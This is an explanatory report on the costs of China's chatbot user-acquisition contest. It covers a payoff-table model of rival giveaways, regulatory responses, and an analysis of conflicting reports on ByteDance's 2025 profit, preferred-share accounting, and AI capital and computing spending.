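Critics have a more recent precedent in food delivery. On 2 July 2025, Alibaba's Taobao Flash Sale began a 50-billion-yuan subsidy campaign that included weekly coupons worth 188 yuan. Its rival Meituan matched the offers, and orders reached a record high (TechNode, *Ele.me, Meituan, JD.com summoned for talks by Chinese authorities*, 2025). Diners could compare the apps before every meal and use the cheaper one, so each company had to keep paying to retain the same customers. The cost reduced Alibaba's profit.

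The comparison is too favorable to chatbots in one respect, because delivery platforms already earned commissions from restaurants and so knew how a loyal customer could become profitable. Sun drew a different lesson from the delivery industry, that spending can win a market when competing services are much alike. Sun thought chatbots still differed too much in quality for that to work. By June 2026, however, analysts saw the gaps between Chinese models narrowing, according to *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026). That weakens Sun's objection to marketing, because an average model is closer in quality to the best ones. Users can also replace one chatbot with another more easily.

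### How two companies can both lose

Suppose companies A and B offer equally good chatbots to 100 million people. Each person chooses one and brings its owner 100 yuan in profit after computing costs, so the market is worth 10 billion yuan. Without giveaways, each company gets 50 million users. A giveaway costs the company running it 2 billion yuan. If only one company runs a giveaway, it attracts 80 million users, but if both do, each again gets 50 million.

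| Profit in billions of yuan | B gives nothing | B runs a giveaway |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives nothing** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 2, B: 6 |
| **A runs a giveaway** | A: 6, B: 2 | A: 3, B: 3 |

If B gives nothing, A can raise its profit from 5 billion to 6 billion by running a giveaway. If B runs one, A earns 3 billion by doing the same and only 2 billion by staying out. So A earns more by running a giveaway whether or not B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore run giveaways, and each earns 3 billion instead of the 5 billion it would have earned if neither had. Users receive the combined difference of 4 billion as gifts.

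Tencent's fear of losing its existing business adds to the pressure to pay. Suppose the company that stays out also loses 3 billion yuan of advertising profit, leaving it with a loss of 1 billion. Running a giveaway then looks even better, but when both companies run one, each still earns only 3 billion. The need to defend existing business explains why a company might pay, but it doesn't make the contest profitable.

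Lasting habits can reverse the result if the gifts bring in people who would never otherwise have used a chatbot. Say the two giveaways add 60 million lasting users who bring in the same 100 yuan each. The market grows to 16 billion yuan, and each company earns 8 billion. After subtracting the 2 billion it gave away, each is left with 6 billion, more than the original 5 billion. The companies need 40 million lasting newcomers to break even. Habits among people who already used a chatbot do not help the two companies together, because they only shift users from one company to the other.

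If the gifts have no lasting effect on anyone, a company should keep its money, because even if it is the only one giving, it ends up with half the market and 3 billion yuan. Critics who say that users leave when the gifts stop are therefore saying that the companies are making a mistake, while those who say that competing gifts cancel out are saying that each company acts sensibly and both still lose.

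The spending can also be justified if only one company survives. Suppose the giveaways drive one company out, and the other, free of competition, earns 200 yuan from each of the 100 million people. The winner makes 18 billion yuan after paying for its giveaways, and the loser loses 2 billion. If each company has an even chance of winning, its expected profit is 8 billion yuan, more than it would earn by sharing the market peacefully.

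The gamble looks much worse with four equally matched companies. Each could expect 3 billion yuan, compared with 2.5 billion from sharing the original market, but three of the four would lose everything they spent. Users would also pay for their gifts later through higher prices. The payment contest between Alipay and WeChat Pay gives little reason to bet on a single winner, since both survived.

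In the example, if only one company stops giving gifts, its profit falls from 3 billion yuan to 2 billion. An agreement between competitors to stop could break antitrust law. A government could limit both companies' gifts, which would restore each company's profit to 5 billion yuan, but users would lose their gifts.

### What the Chinese authorities have done

On 13 February 2026, three days before the gala, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) held talks with Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Douyin, JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale. It published a short statement the next day. SAMR told the companies to obey four laws, which cover unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce (Cheng, 2026, *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition*). It also told them to standardize their promotions and eliminate "involution-style"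 competition, a term Chinese officials use for rivalry that erodes profits without producing much innovation.

The statement did not mention AI, chatbots or red envelopes, either in Cheng's account or in the translation in Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation interviewed platform companies* (2026). The timing suggests a connection, and Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Douyin's owner were all running chatbot campaigns. But the meeting may instead have concerned food delivery, where JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale were the main competitors and which SAMR had already raised with companies in May and July 2025. The law firm CMS's *China regulatory update* linked the summons to AI red envelopes in a heading, but its text said only that the meeting "may have been related" to them.

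The talks did not end the campaigns, some of which ran into March. SAMR also released antitrust guidelines for internet platforms on 14 February, covering exclusive deals and below-cost pricing, according to Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026). The guidelines would be hard to apply to these giveaways, because China's Anti-Monopoly Law restricts below-cost selling by companies that dominate a market, and neither Qwen nor Yuanbao dominated the chatbot market.

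Officials later took more specific action against other kinds of promotion:

- In March, Beijing's city regulators summoned 12 platforms, including Trip.com and JD.com, over competition that allegedly harmed merchants and consumers, as reported in Caixin's *Beijing Summons Tech Giants to Curb Cutthroat Competition* (2026).
- In June, SAMR proposed rules against "irrational" food-delivery subsidies, which would make platforms disclose subsidy data, according to Xu (2026), in *China proposes ban on ‘irrational’ food-delivery subsidies to end price wars*.
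- Also in June, Beijing's regulator criticized shopping platforms for spending less on subsidies than they had advertised, as described in South China Morning Post's *618 shopping frenzy grows, Beijing warns e-commerce giants over price-war tactics*.
- In September, SAMR's vice minister Shu Wei said its campaign against involution would continue under the 2026–30 national plan and promised cost investigations of companies that lead "malicious" price competition, according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026).

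None of these actions specifically targeted gifts for chatbot users. The food-delivery rules might still affect a repeat of Alibaba's tea offer, because Taobao Flash Sale handled many of the orders. The rules would be harder to apply to a cash draw like Yuanbao's. SAMR also mentioned an inquiry into subsidies on e-commerce platforms and a revision of the Price Law in its review of the first half of 2026, according to Beijing News's *市场监管总局全链条治理内卷式竞争* (2026).

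The government has reasons to tolerate the chatbot campaigns. At a meeting on 16 October, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for wider use of AI across the economy. It also approved in principle the draft amendment to the Price Law and called for action against disorderly low-price competition, according to Xinhua's *国常会* (2026). A giveaway that teaches millions of people to use AI supports wider use of the technology but may conflict with the effort to curb low-price competition.

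### The facts in dispute

The two sides disagree about four matters that evidence could settle:

1. **How far did ByteDance's profit fall, and why?** A collapse caused by the pursuit of users would suggest that even the market leader was paying too much for them. A fall caused by chips for other purposes, or by accounting items, would say little about the contest.
2. **How much did the contest cost?** The announced gifts were small beside the companies' revenue, but advertising, computing and lost advertising space could add much more.
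3. **Did the users stay?** The companies need lasting newcomers, and people who merely moved from one chatbot to another do not count toward that total.
4. **Can the companies earn money from those who stayed?** The example assumed a profit of 100 yuan per person. If answering someone's questions costs more than that person ever brings in, success at keeping users makes the loss larger.

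## How far ByteDance's 2025 profit fell

Reports of ByteDance's net profit for 2025 range from about $9 billion to about $50 billion. The lowest figure would mean profit fell by almost three-quarters from 2024, and the highest would mean it rose by half. All the figures come from unnamed people or from calculations based on what those people told reporters.

### The conflicting figures

ByteDance made a net profit of about $33 billion on revenue of $155 billion in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Drives ByteDance’s 29% Growth While China Business Slows* (2025). By December 2025, Bloomberg's sources had reported a profit of about $40 billion for the first three quarters of 2025, and ByteDance had passed its internal target for the full year. The Standard's *ByteDance valued at 550 billion in proposed share sale by General Atlantic*, a Reuters report from February 2026, put the likely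 profit for 2025 at about $48 billion.

The reports of a fall of more than 70% followed on 20 April. Five weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) again put the 2025 profit at roughly $50 billion, this time as profit already earned. In September, the technology news site The Information reported a lower figure from people with knowledge of the results. Its article, *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, was mainly about 2026, but IT之家's *因AI投入加大，消息称字节跳动今年上半年利润降至200亿美元* (2026) also cited it for a 2025 profit of $42 billion.

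| Date of report | Source | Net profit for 2025 | Change from $33 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Bloomberg | on track for about $50 billion | up about 50% |
| February 2026 | Reuters, in The Standard | could reach about $48 billion | up about 45% |
| 20 April 2026 | Lv | about $9 billion, by Lv's calculation | down more than 70% |
| May 2026 | Bloomberg Law | roughly $50 billion | up about 50% |
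| September 2026 | The Information, in IT之家 | $42 billion | up 27% |

Several Chinese outlets carried the 70% figure, but they may all have got it from one person. Yang, in *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges*, and Lv each cited a single insider, and the insider gave the same revenue growth rates in both reports. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) described the numbers as disclosed by ByteDance, but the company had not confirmed them and did not reply to Yang.

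The unidentified source's revenue figures were accurate. ByteDance took in $39 billion abroad in 2024, which leaves about $116 billion for China. Growth of nearly 50% abroad and about 20% at home gives a total of roughly $198 billion for 2025, and The Information's sources later put it at about $200 billion. The source therefore probably did not invent the profit figure, and may have been using a different definition of profit.

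The 70% figure makes little sense as a description of how the business performed. According to The Information, ByteDance made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, a single-digit percentage less than a year earlier, so it must have earned between $20 billion and $22 billion in the first half of 2025. If it made less than $10 billion for the full year, it must have lost more than $10 billion in the second half. AI spending is unlikely to explain such a loss, because ByteDance spent even more on AI in the following six months and earned $20 billion.

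The two high figures are not fully consistent either. If ByteDance earned at most $22 billion in the first half of 2025 and $40 billion by the end of September, it made at least $18 billion in the third quarter, after averaging no more than $11 billion in each of the first two. Sales were not growing nearly fast enough to explain that increase. Bloomberg's sources and The Information's probably defined profit differently, for example by including or excluding gains on investments.

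### Li Liang's reply

Li Liang, a vice-president at ByteDance's Douyin Group, responded to the April reports in an online post. Li did not deny the 70% fall. According to The Standard, Li said the figure followed International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the accounting rules that companies use in most large economies outside the United States. Li said changes in preferred stock and in the cost of options had affected the figure, and that revenue and profit both grew if those items were excluded.

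Accounts of the post differ on how much these items mattered. In Caixin's account, Li called them the main cause of the fall and said they did not reflect the company's actual operations. In The Standard's account, Li mentioned them alongside rising investment in emerging businesses, which leaves more room for AI as a cause.

Li acknowledged that the operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) fell slightly in the second half of 2025, but by less than the media had reported. Li attributed the drop to slower growth in Douyin's e-commerce business and increased investment in emerging businesses. AI is one of those emerging businesses, but the e-commerce slowdown is unrelated to chatbots.

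The Information's figure of $120 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, up about 30%, implies about $92 billion a year earlier. That agrees with the quarterly figures of more than $43 billion and about $48 billion that Hu, Zhu and Wu of Reuters reported in August 2025. By this rough calculation, net profit was 22% to 24% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 19% to 20% in the second half, a fall of roughly two to five percentage points. "Slightly" understates a fall at the upper end of that range, but even five points is far too small to explain a 70% drop in profit.

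### How an investor's shares become a debt

Private technology companies often raise money by selling *convertible preferred shares*, which investors can typically exchange for ordinary shares, usually when the company lists on a stock exchange. The shares may also let investors demand their money back under agreed conditions, for instance if the company has not listed by a certain date.

Under the international accounting standard IAS 32, a preferred share is a liability, or debt, if its holder can make the company buy it back, as IFRScommunity's *Financial Liabilities vs Equity (IAS 32)* explains. If only the company can choose to buy it back, and nothing else obliges the company to pay, the share counts as equity, the owners' stake in the business.

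Holders of convertible preferred shares can exchange them for ordinary shares, so the preferred shares become more valuable as the company does. Companies commonly record them as a debt at *fair value*, an estimate of what a buyer would pay for them, and revise the estimate whenever they prepare accounts. Unlike a loan, this debt therefore grows when the company does well. If the estimate rises by $10 billion, the company's debt rises by $10 billion and its profit falls by the same amount.

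No cash leaves the company. The investors hold the same shares as before, and the company has only changed the value it records for them. The result looks perverse because the company deducts the investors' gain from its profit but mostly leaves out the reason for that gain, which is the rising value of its own brand, software and audience.

Suppose preferred shareholders are entitled to 20% of a company. In the second year, the business earns more and its value rises by half. In the third year, its earnings stay the same, but investors become somewhat less enthusiastic.

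| Billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before revaluing the preferred shares | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Value of the whole company at year's end | 100 | 150 | 120 |
| Value of the preferred shares (20%) | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Effect of the revaluation on profit | 0 | −10 | +6 |
| **Reported net profit** | **10** | **2** | **18** |

The company was also worth $100 billion at the start of the first year. In the second year, the business earns 20% more, but reported net profit falls by 80%. In the third year, net profit rises ninefold because the company's value has fallen.

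When the company lists, the preferred shares normally turn into ordinary ones. Their holders can no longer demand repayment, so the company moves the whole amount from debt to equity without paying anyone.

### Xiaomi's loss and ByteDance's own

The phone maker Xiaomi reported a loss of 43.9 billion yuan for 2017, the last full year before it listed in Hong Kong. Its operating profit was 12.2 billion yuan, more than three times the 2016 figure. Xiaomi's prospectus also gives an adjusted profit of 5.4 billion yuan, which excludes changes in the value of its convertible preferred shares, staff share awards, gains on investments and some acquisition costs. An investor who looked only at the loss would have thought that a profitable, fast-growing company was failing.

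ByteDance's 2021 results are a precedent. In August 2022 the company gave employees in its stock program more than 100 pages of financial information, according to ETCentric's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Sees Losses Rise but Shows Profit*. The Wall Street Journal saw the report, and Fox Business' *TikTok parent ByteDance sees losses swell in push for growth* carried the Journal's account. ByteDance had a net loss of $84.9 billion in 2021, more than its revenue of $61.7 billion. Changes in the value of convertible securities made up $75.6 billion of the loss, while the operating loss was $7.15 billion.

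ByteDance's net loss shrank to $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2022, from $29.1 billion a year earlier. Fox Business suggested that ByteDance might have lowered its own valuation after the Chinese government's crackdown on technology companies. If so, the company's worse prospects would have improved its reported result, as in the third year of the example above.

The Chinese outlet LatePost explained the 2021 loss with a simpler example, which Pandaily's *ByteDance Did Not Lose $84.9B in 2021 as Claimed* repeated. If investors buy in when a company is worth $10 billion and it rises to $50 billion, the company records a loss of $40 billion. That figure is right only if those investors own the whole company. Founders and employees usually hold ordinary shares, and the company records no loss when those shares gain value.

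The 2021 accounts show that ByteDance had securities that could distort its profit by tens of billions of dollars. Investors may have converted some or sold them back since then, so the accounts can't be used to tell how many remained in 2025.

### Why option costs are different

Li's second item was the cost of employee options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. A company that grants options records their value as a staff cost even though it pays no cash at the time. Under a separate standard, IFRS 2, the company bases this cost on the options' value when it granted them if it will settle them in shares. If it will settle them in cash, it revises the cost as the share price changes, much as it does with preferred shares.

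ByteDance's share price still rose. Twice a year the company uses its own money to buy shares back from employees. It offered about $181 a share in autumn 2024 and planned to offer $200.41 in autumn 2025, about 11% more. In the fourth quarter of 2025 it also began testing a separate virtual share plan tied to its AI model business. ByteDance granted these shares at $10 and later set a buyback price of $13.08, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance 2025 profit plunges over 70% as AI spending surges* (2026).

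Li was using a familiar measure, as Chinese internet companies commonly exclude both of Li's items when they present their results. Kuaishou, which runs a video app that competes with Douyin, excludes share awards and changes in the value of preferred shares from its adjusted figure.

The argument for excluding preferred shares is much stronger than the argument for excluding options. Engineers accept options as part of their pay and would want higher salaries without them. The buybacks also use cash. Lv's source mentioned the pressure to retain talent as one of the demands on ByteDance's money, so some of the option cost that Li excluded may have been a form of AI spending. Li did not give the amount.

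### Whether ByteDance's value rose enough

Lv's estimate of $9 billion assumed that the $33 billion for 2024 followed the same accounting rules as the 70% figure. If it did, net profit under IFRS was at most $9.9 billion in 2025. Preferred shares and options must then have cost at least $32 billion to reconcile that profit with the $42 billion figure, or at least $40 billion to reconcile it with the $50 billion figure.

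Whether preferred shares could have cost that much depends on how far ByteDance's value rose during 2025, and there is no single market price for the company. Its valuation in its own share buybacks rose slightly, from about $300 billion in 2024, according to The Standard's *ByteDance to buy back US staff shares at US312b valuation*, to more than $330 billion in autumn 2025. At the start of 2026, Ramaswamy and Yang still found a value of around $330 billion in data from Caplight, which tracks trading in private companies' shares.

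In November 2025 the venture firm Capital Today paid far more, buying a block of shares at a valuation of $480 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance’s Valuation Soars to $480 Billion in Share Auction* (2025). The asking price had implied $360 billion. But the block was priced at only about $200 million, so a few eager bidders were enough to set the $480 billion valuation. At about the same time, another investor, HSG, was moving ByteDance shares into a new fund at a valuation of $350 billion to $370 billion.

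The next table starts from $300 billion and multiplies three possible increases by three possible stakes for the preferred shareholders. The stakes are assumptions because ByteDance does not publish the actual figure.

| Value at the end of 2025 | Charge if preferred shareholders have 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $330 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion | $18 billion |
| $360 billion | $12 billion | $24 billion | $36 billion |
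| $480 billion | $36 billion | $72 billion | $108 billion |

If ByteDance used its buyback price, preferred shares alone cannot explain the gap. The company's value would have risen by $30 billion, so the charge could not exceed that even if preferred shareholders owned the entire company, and options would have to account for the rest. Preferred shares could explain the whole gap if ByteDance used a value of $360 billion and their holders owned 60% of the company, or if it used $480 billion and they owned 20%. But a value of $480 billion and a 60% stake would have turned the year's profit into a loss of more than $50 billion, which nobody has reported.

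The starting value is uncertain too. By March 2025, at least three large investors, SoftBank, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, had raised their estimates of ByteDance's value above $400 billion. If ByteDance's accountants valued the company at $400 billion at the start of the year and $480 billion at the end, a 60% stake would produce a charge of $48 billion. That is close to what the charge would have to be for Li's explanation to work if the higher profit figure is right.

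Li's account can therefore reconcile the figures under several plausible assumptions, but not all. Published financial statements would settle the matter by showing how many redeemable preferred shares remained, how ByteDance valued them at the beginning and end of 2025, how much it expensed for options, and what its 2024 profit was under the same rules. If that profit was $25 billion instead of $33 billion, a 70% fall would leave no more than $7.5 billion, and Lv's estimate would be too high.

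For now, the most likely explanation is that ByteDance's profit before these items rose to between $42 billion and $50 billion, and that a charge involving little or no cash caused most of the reported fall. If so, Semafor's explanation that AI spending caused the fall is largely wrong.

### The margin in the first half of 2026

AI spending did begin to reduce ByteDance's profit, but later and on a smaller scale. In the first half of 2026, revenue rose about 30% to about $120 billion, while net profit slipped to about $20 billion. That was about 16.7% of revenue, down from 21% in 2024 and 26% in 2023, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). ByteDance did not comment on the figures.

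The $20 billion almost certainly leaves out changes in the value of preferred shares. 董 cites a Caplight estimate that the company was worth $630 billion by September, nearly double the figure from the start of the year. If ByteDance had recorded even half of that increase by the end of June, a 20% stake would have produced a charge of $30 billion, more than the reported profit. ByteDance's own price has also risen, with The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation* reporting a planned buyback at a valuation 20% above the previous year's. The company's IFRS profit for 2026 could therefore look alarming again, however its business performs.

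The margin shows the strain on the business better than the 70% figure does. First-half revenue grew by about $28 billion from a year earlier, but costs grew by $28 billion to $30 billion, or about 40%. At the previous year's margin, ByteDance would have earned $26 billion to $29 billion. The shortfall of $6 billion to $9 billion is substantial, but a company still earning $20 billion in six months can afford it.

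董 names AI spending as the main reason for the decline. Other costs may have contributed. Yang reports that ByteDance told its shareholders to expect additional compliance costs overseas in 2026. The Standard reported in April that the new data security joint venture for TikTok in the United States would put pressure on the net margin. Li had blamed part of the 2025 dip on slower growth in Douyin's e-commerce, and that slowdown may have continued. None of the reports divides the shortfall among these causes, or separates the cost of answering Doubao's users from the cost of the AI services that ByteDance sells to other companies.

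## What ByteDance spent on AI

ByteDance spent about 150 billion yuan ($21 billion) in 2025 on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. Outsiders have estimated what the company pays to train models, answer Doubao's users and promote the app, but the estimates overlap because ByteDance uses the same chips for more than one of these purposes.

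### Chips and data centers

ByteDance first planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, more than half of it on chips, according to a Financial Times report relayed in SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* put the budget for AI processors at about 85 billion yuan. DigiBanglaTech's *ByteDance Plans $14.3bn AI Chip Investment in 2026* (2026) gave a slightly higher figure for 2026, nearly 100 billion yuan, up from about 85 billion spent on Nvidia's chips in 2025. Chips therefore make up between half and two-thirds of the planned total, and most of the rest pays for buildings, power supply, networks and cooling.

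By May 2026, ByteDance had raised its planned spending for the year to more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). One of Feng's sources partly attributed the increase to rising memory chip prices, so some of the extra money would buy no additional computing power. ByteDance was also giving Chinese chips a larger share of the budget. The United States had approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Beijing had not yet let Chinese companies import it.

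Later that month, Bloomberg Law reported that ByteDance was discussing capital expenditure of up to $70 billion for 2026, with much of the money coming from its 2025 profit. That would be more than three times the $21 billion reported for 2025, but Bloomberg's sources called it "more than double", so they may have been using a higher figure for 2025.

Some of the money is going abroad. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* lists a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data center in Finland. The Thai project would cost more than ByteDance's reported capital expenditure in 2025, so ByteDance will presumably pay for it over several years.

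In September 2026 ByteDance arranged a $29.6 billion loan from a group of banks, which had offered enough for it to borrow more than it first planned, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). Darth Sahara's *ByteDance заняла $29,6 млрд одним кредитом* (2026) reported that the loan was Asia's second-largest dollar deal of the year and was for AI projects and data centers in Southeast Asia. ByteDance was also raising money by selling its games unit, Moonton, to Saudi Arabia's Savvy Games Group for more than $6 billion, according to CnTechPost.

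A loan reduces profit by the interest charged, not by the amount borrowed. If the banks charge 5%, for example, ByteDance will pay about $1.5 billion a year in interest. The data centers the loan pays for will reduce profit separately, as they wear out.

ByteDance uses about a fifth of China's data center capacity and leases most of it from other operators, according to SemiAnalysis research cited in ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). A company can install its own chips in a rented building, so these leases are compatible with heavy spending on chips. Companies usually leave rent out of capital expenditure, so ByteDance's full computing bill is probably higher than the headline figures, though its total rent is unknown.

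### How the spending reaches profit

If ByteDance buys 100 billion yuan of servers and uses them for five years, they lower its profit by 20 billion yuan a year. The effect in the first year depends on when it starts using them. If ByteDance had installed them at a steady pace during the second half of 2025, they would have been in use for an average of three months by the end of December and lowered that year's profit by only 5 billion yuan.

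The following table applies the same method to the reported totals, assuming that ByteDance buys at a steady pace through each year and uses each purchase for five years. It leaves out anything bought before 2025 or after 2026.

| Depreciation in billions of yuan | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 150 billion spent in 2025 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| On 200 billion spent in 2026 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
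| **Total** | **15** | **50** | **70** |
| Total if ByteDance spends $70 billion (490 billion yuan) in 2026 | 15 | 79 | 128 |

A 70% fall from $33 billion is about $23 billion, or some 160 billion yuan. On these assumptions, ByteDance would have deducted only 15 billion yuan of its 150 billion yuan of capital expenditure in 2025, less than a tenth of the reported fall. The similar size of the capital expenditure and the fall therefore doesn't show that one caused the other. For depreciation to account for the whole fall, ByteDance would have had to buy about 1.6 trillion yuan of equipment that year, which is more than its revenue.

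Five years may be too long a useful life for AI chips, because newer chips quickly outperform them. 高 and 陈 (2026) noted in *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%* that companies in China and Silicon Valley have not settled how long they should expect to use the chips. A three-year life would raise the 2025 depreciation charge to 25 billion yuan, still less than a sixth of the reported fall in profit.

Depreciation matters more in 2026. In the first half of the year, ByteDance earned $6 billion to $9 billion less than it would have at the previous year's margin. By the method used in the table, depreciation on equipment bought since the start of 2025 would have been about 16 billion yuan ($2.3 billion) higher than in the first half of 2025, or 27 billion yuan ($3.9 billion) higher if the equipment is assumed to last three years. That could explain between a quarter and nearly two-thirds of the shortfall.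 Rent, electricity, staff and costs unrelated to AI could explain much of the rest.

### Training and staff

ByteDance has not disclosed what it spends on training. One person in the industry told 高 and 陈 that a complete training run for Seedance 2.0, its video model, would cost several hundred million yuan. The same person thought that language models cost three to five times as much overall, because companies train more versions and train each for longer. That suggests the models behind Doubao cost a few billion yuan to train, but the estimate is rough and may leave out failed experiments. Much of the cost is wear on chips that ByteDance already counts as capital expenditure.

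Developers can train a model more cheaply through *distillation*, which means training it on a stronger model's answers. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told an internal meeting in July 2026 that the company would not distill leading American models, even if it fell behind Chinese rivals for a time, according to 董. ByteDance is designing its own chip for running models, which adds to research costs now but could make answers cheaper later.

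The cost of AI staff is unknown too. ByteDance began a drive in March 2026 to hire more than 7,000 interns, mainly for AI and other research and development, and it doubled the team that checks training data to more than 3,000 people. Pay for top researchers probably adds more to the cost than either. The share plan tied to ByteDance's AI models suggests the company is working hard to keep these researchers.

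### What free users cost

Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, regularly announces how many tokens Doubao's models process. According to 李 (2026), in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*, the daily figure rose from 120 billion in May 2024 to more than 180 trillion by June 2026, a 1,500-fold increase. It was just over 50 trillion in December 2025 and more than tripled in the next six months.

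The increase in free users explains only part of that recent growth. Doubao's daily users roughly doubled, from about 100 million in December to more than 200 million by the middle of 2026, while token use rose about 3.6-fold. Either each person was using Doubao much more or other uses of the models were growing faster. Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, pointed to programming, video and AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The number of companies using more than 1 trillion tokens a year also doubled in six months, to over 200, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026).

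Estimates of what free users cost vary enormously:

- **Tens of millions of yuan a day.** 高 and 陈 calculated this for the Doubao app in May 2026 from Volcano Engine's public prices, its profit margin and people's habits in the app. They also judged that Seedance's sales of just over 1 billion yuan a month would roughly cover the app's computing, which implies about 33 million yuan a day.
- **130 million to 240 million yuan a day.** 虎嗅网 cited these figures from two brokerages, Guolian Securities and Minsheng Securities, which assumed that Doubao used its cheapest model.
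- **720 million yuan a day.** 虎嗅网 also multiplied all 180 trillion tokens by a cost of 4 yuan per million.

The highest estimate, 263 billion yuan a year, is not believable for the app. It includes tokens that businesses paid for. According to a breakdown that 虎嗅网 quotes from an online forum for programmers, hardware depreciation makes up 58% of the cost of an answer. At that share, ByteDance would be deducting more than 150 billion yuan a year for the hardware. If the hardware lasts five years, it would have cost over 750 billion yuan, about five times ByteDance's total capital expenditure in 2025.

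高 and 陈's estimate is the most useful because it starts from what people do in the app. A user who only types questions for 15 to 20 minutes a day costs a few hundredths of a yuan. Reasoning, voice and video calls, and questions about pictures cost several times as much, sometimes dozens of times. A total of 33 million yuan a day for 200 million daily users averages about 0.17 yuan per user a day, or 60 yuan a year.

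That adds up to about 12 billion yuan a year, at least six times the estimated cost of Doubao's New Year campaign. Computing is therefore probably ByteDance's main running cost in the contest.

The bill for 2025 must have been lower because the app had far fewer users. Even if the brokerages' highest figure for 2026 is right, scaling it down to December's 50 trillion tokens gives about 67 million yuan a day. A full year at that rate would cost 24 billion yuan, or 15% of the reported fall in profit. Usage in December was also high for 2025, and ByteDance was already paying for some of this computing in 2024, so the increase in spending that could have reduced profit was smaller still.

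### Sales to businesses

ByteDance uses the same family of models for Doubao and for Volcano Engine customers, who pay per token. The daily token count includes both a bank summarizing documents and a student asking Doubao for help with homework, though only the student is part of the contest for chatbot users.

Models on China's public clouds processed 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, and Volcano Engine handled 49.5% of them, according to 证券时报. That share is about 2.6 trillion a day. Doubao's models processed a total of under 18 trillion a day in mid-2025 and just over 50 trillion a day at the end of the year. If the cloud figure covers only outside customers, those customers used roughly a tenth of the Doubao models' tokens in 2025. Doubao, ByteDance's other apps and its employees would have used the rest.

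Sales figures fit that reading. Volcano Engine earned around 1.5 billion yuan from selling access to models in 2025, according to KrASIA, or about 1.6 yuan per million tokens if the two figures cover the same business. That is a plausible price for ByteDance's cheaper models. The revenue equals about 1% of the 150 billion yuan of capital expenditure, so business customers offset almost none of the cost of AI in 2025.

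By April 2026, Volcano Engine had raised its sales target for the year to 15 billion yuan, ten times the 2025 figure. Volcano Engine's head says in KrASIA's *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race* that more than half of its income from models in 2026 has come from Seedance. Studios use Seedance to make short dramas and animated series, and ByteDance would need chips to produce those videos even if Doubao did not exist.

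### Promoting Doubao

Promoting Doubao on Douyin and Toutiao costs ByteDance little in cash, but it gives up advertising income. There is no public figure for this loss. ByteDance's revenue in China in 2025 was about $140 billion, or nearly 1 trillion yuan. If half of this came from advertising and links to Doubao took up 1% of the advertising space, ByteDance would have given up about 5 billion yuan, more than twice the estimated cost of the New Year campaign. The loss could be much smaller, because ByteDance can put the links where advertisers pay little or show them to people who ignore other advertisements.

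Even a generous estimate of this lost income would not explain the reported fall in profit. On the same assumptions, Doubao would have had to take up about a third of ByteDance's advertising space in China to cost the company 160 billion yuan. Losing that much income would also have weakened revenue, but ByteDance's revenue in China rose by about 20% in 2025.

ByteDance has not disclosed how much it spent on paid advertising for Doubao in 2025, or the cost of the smartphone it developed with ZTE, which has a built-in Doubao assistant. The fee for ByteDance's place in the 2026 New Year gala is also unknown.

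The best figure for Doubao's marketing is therefore DataEye's estimate of 1.5 billion to 2 billion yuan for the New Year campaign, which Diandian published. That is about 1% of the reported 160 billion yuan fall in profit. The campaign also came too late to affect ByteDance's 2025 result, apart from any preparations the company paid for that year.

### What ByteDance would have spent anyway

Adding up the amounts in the next table would count some chip spending twice, because capital expenditure includes the chips and the cost of training models and answering users includes their depreciation.

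| Type of spending | 2025 | 2026 | Connection to the contest for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | about 150 billion yuan | more than 200 billion yuan planned; up to $70 billion discussed | partial |
| AI chips, included above | about 85 billion yuan | 85–100 billion yuan in early plans | partial |
| Training models | unknown | unknown | partial |
| Answering users of the Doubao app | unknown, but less than in 2026 | about 12 billion yuan at May's rate | direct |
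| AI staff | unknown | unknown | mostly indirect |
| Paid marketing for Doubao | unknown | 1.5–2 billion yuan for the New Year campaign | direct |
| Advertising space in ByteDance's own apps | unknown | unknown | direct |

Capital expenditure is by far the largest item and the hardest to attribute to a particular cause. The argument for attributing it to the contest is that ByteDance needed a great many chips to serve 200 million people a day. It also has to build enough capacity for the busiest moments, such as the evening of the gala, and a better model for business customers can help it keep Doubao's users too.

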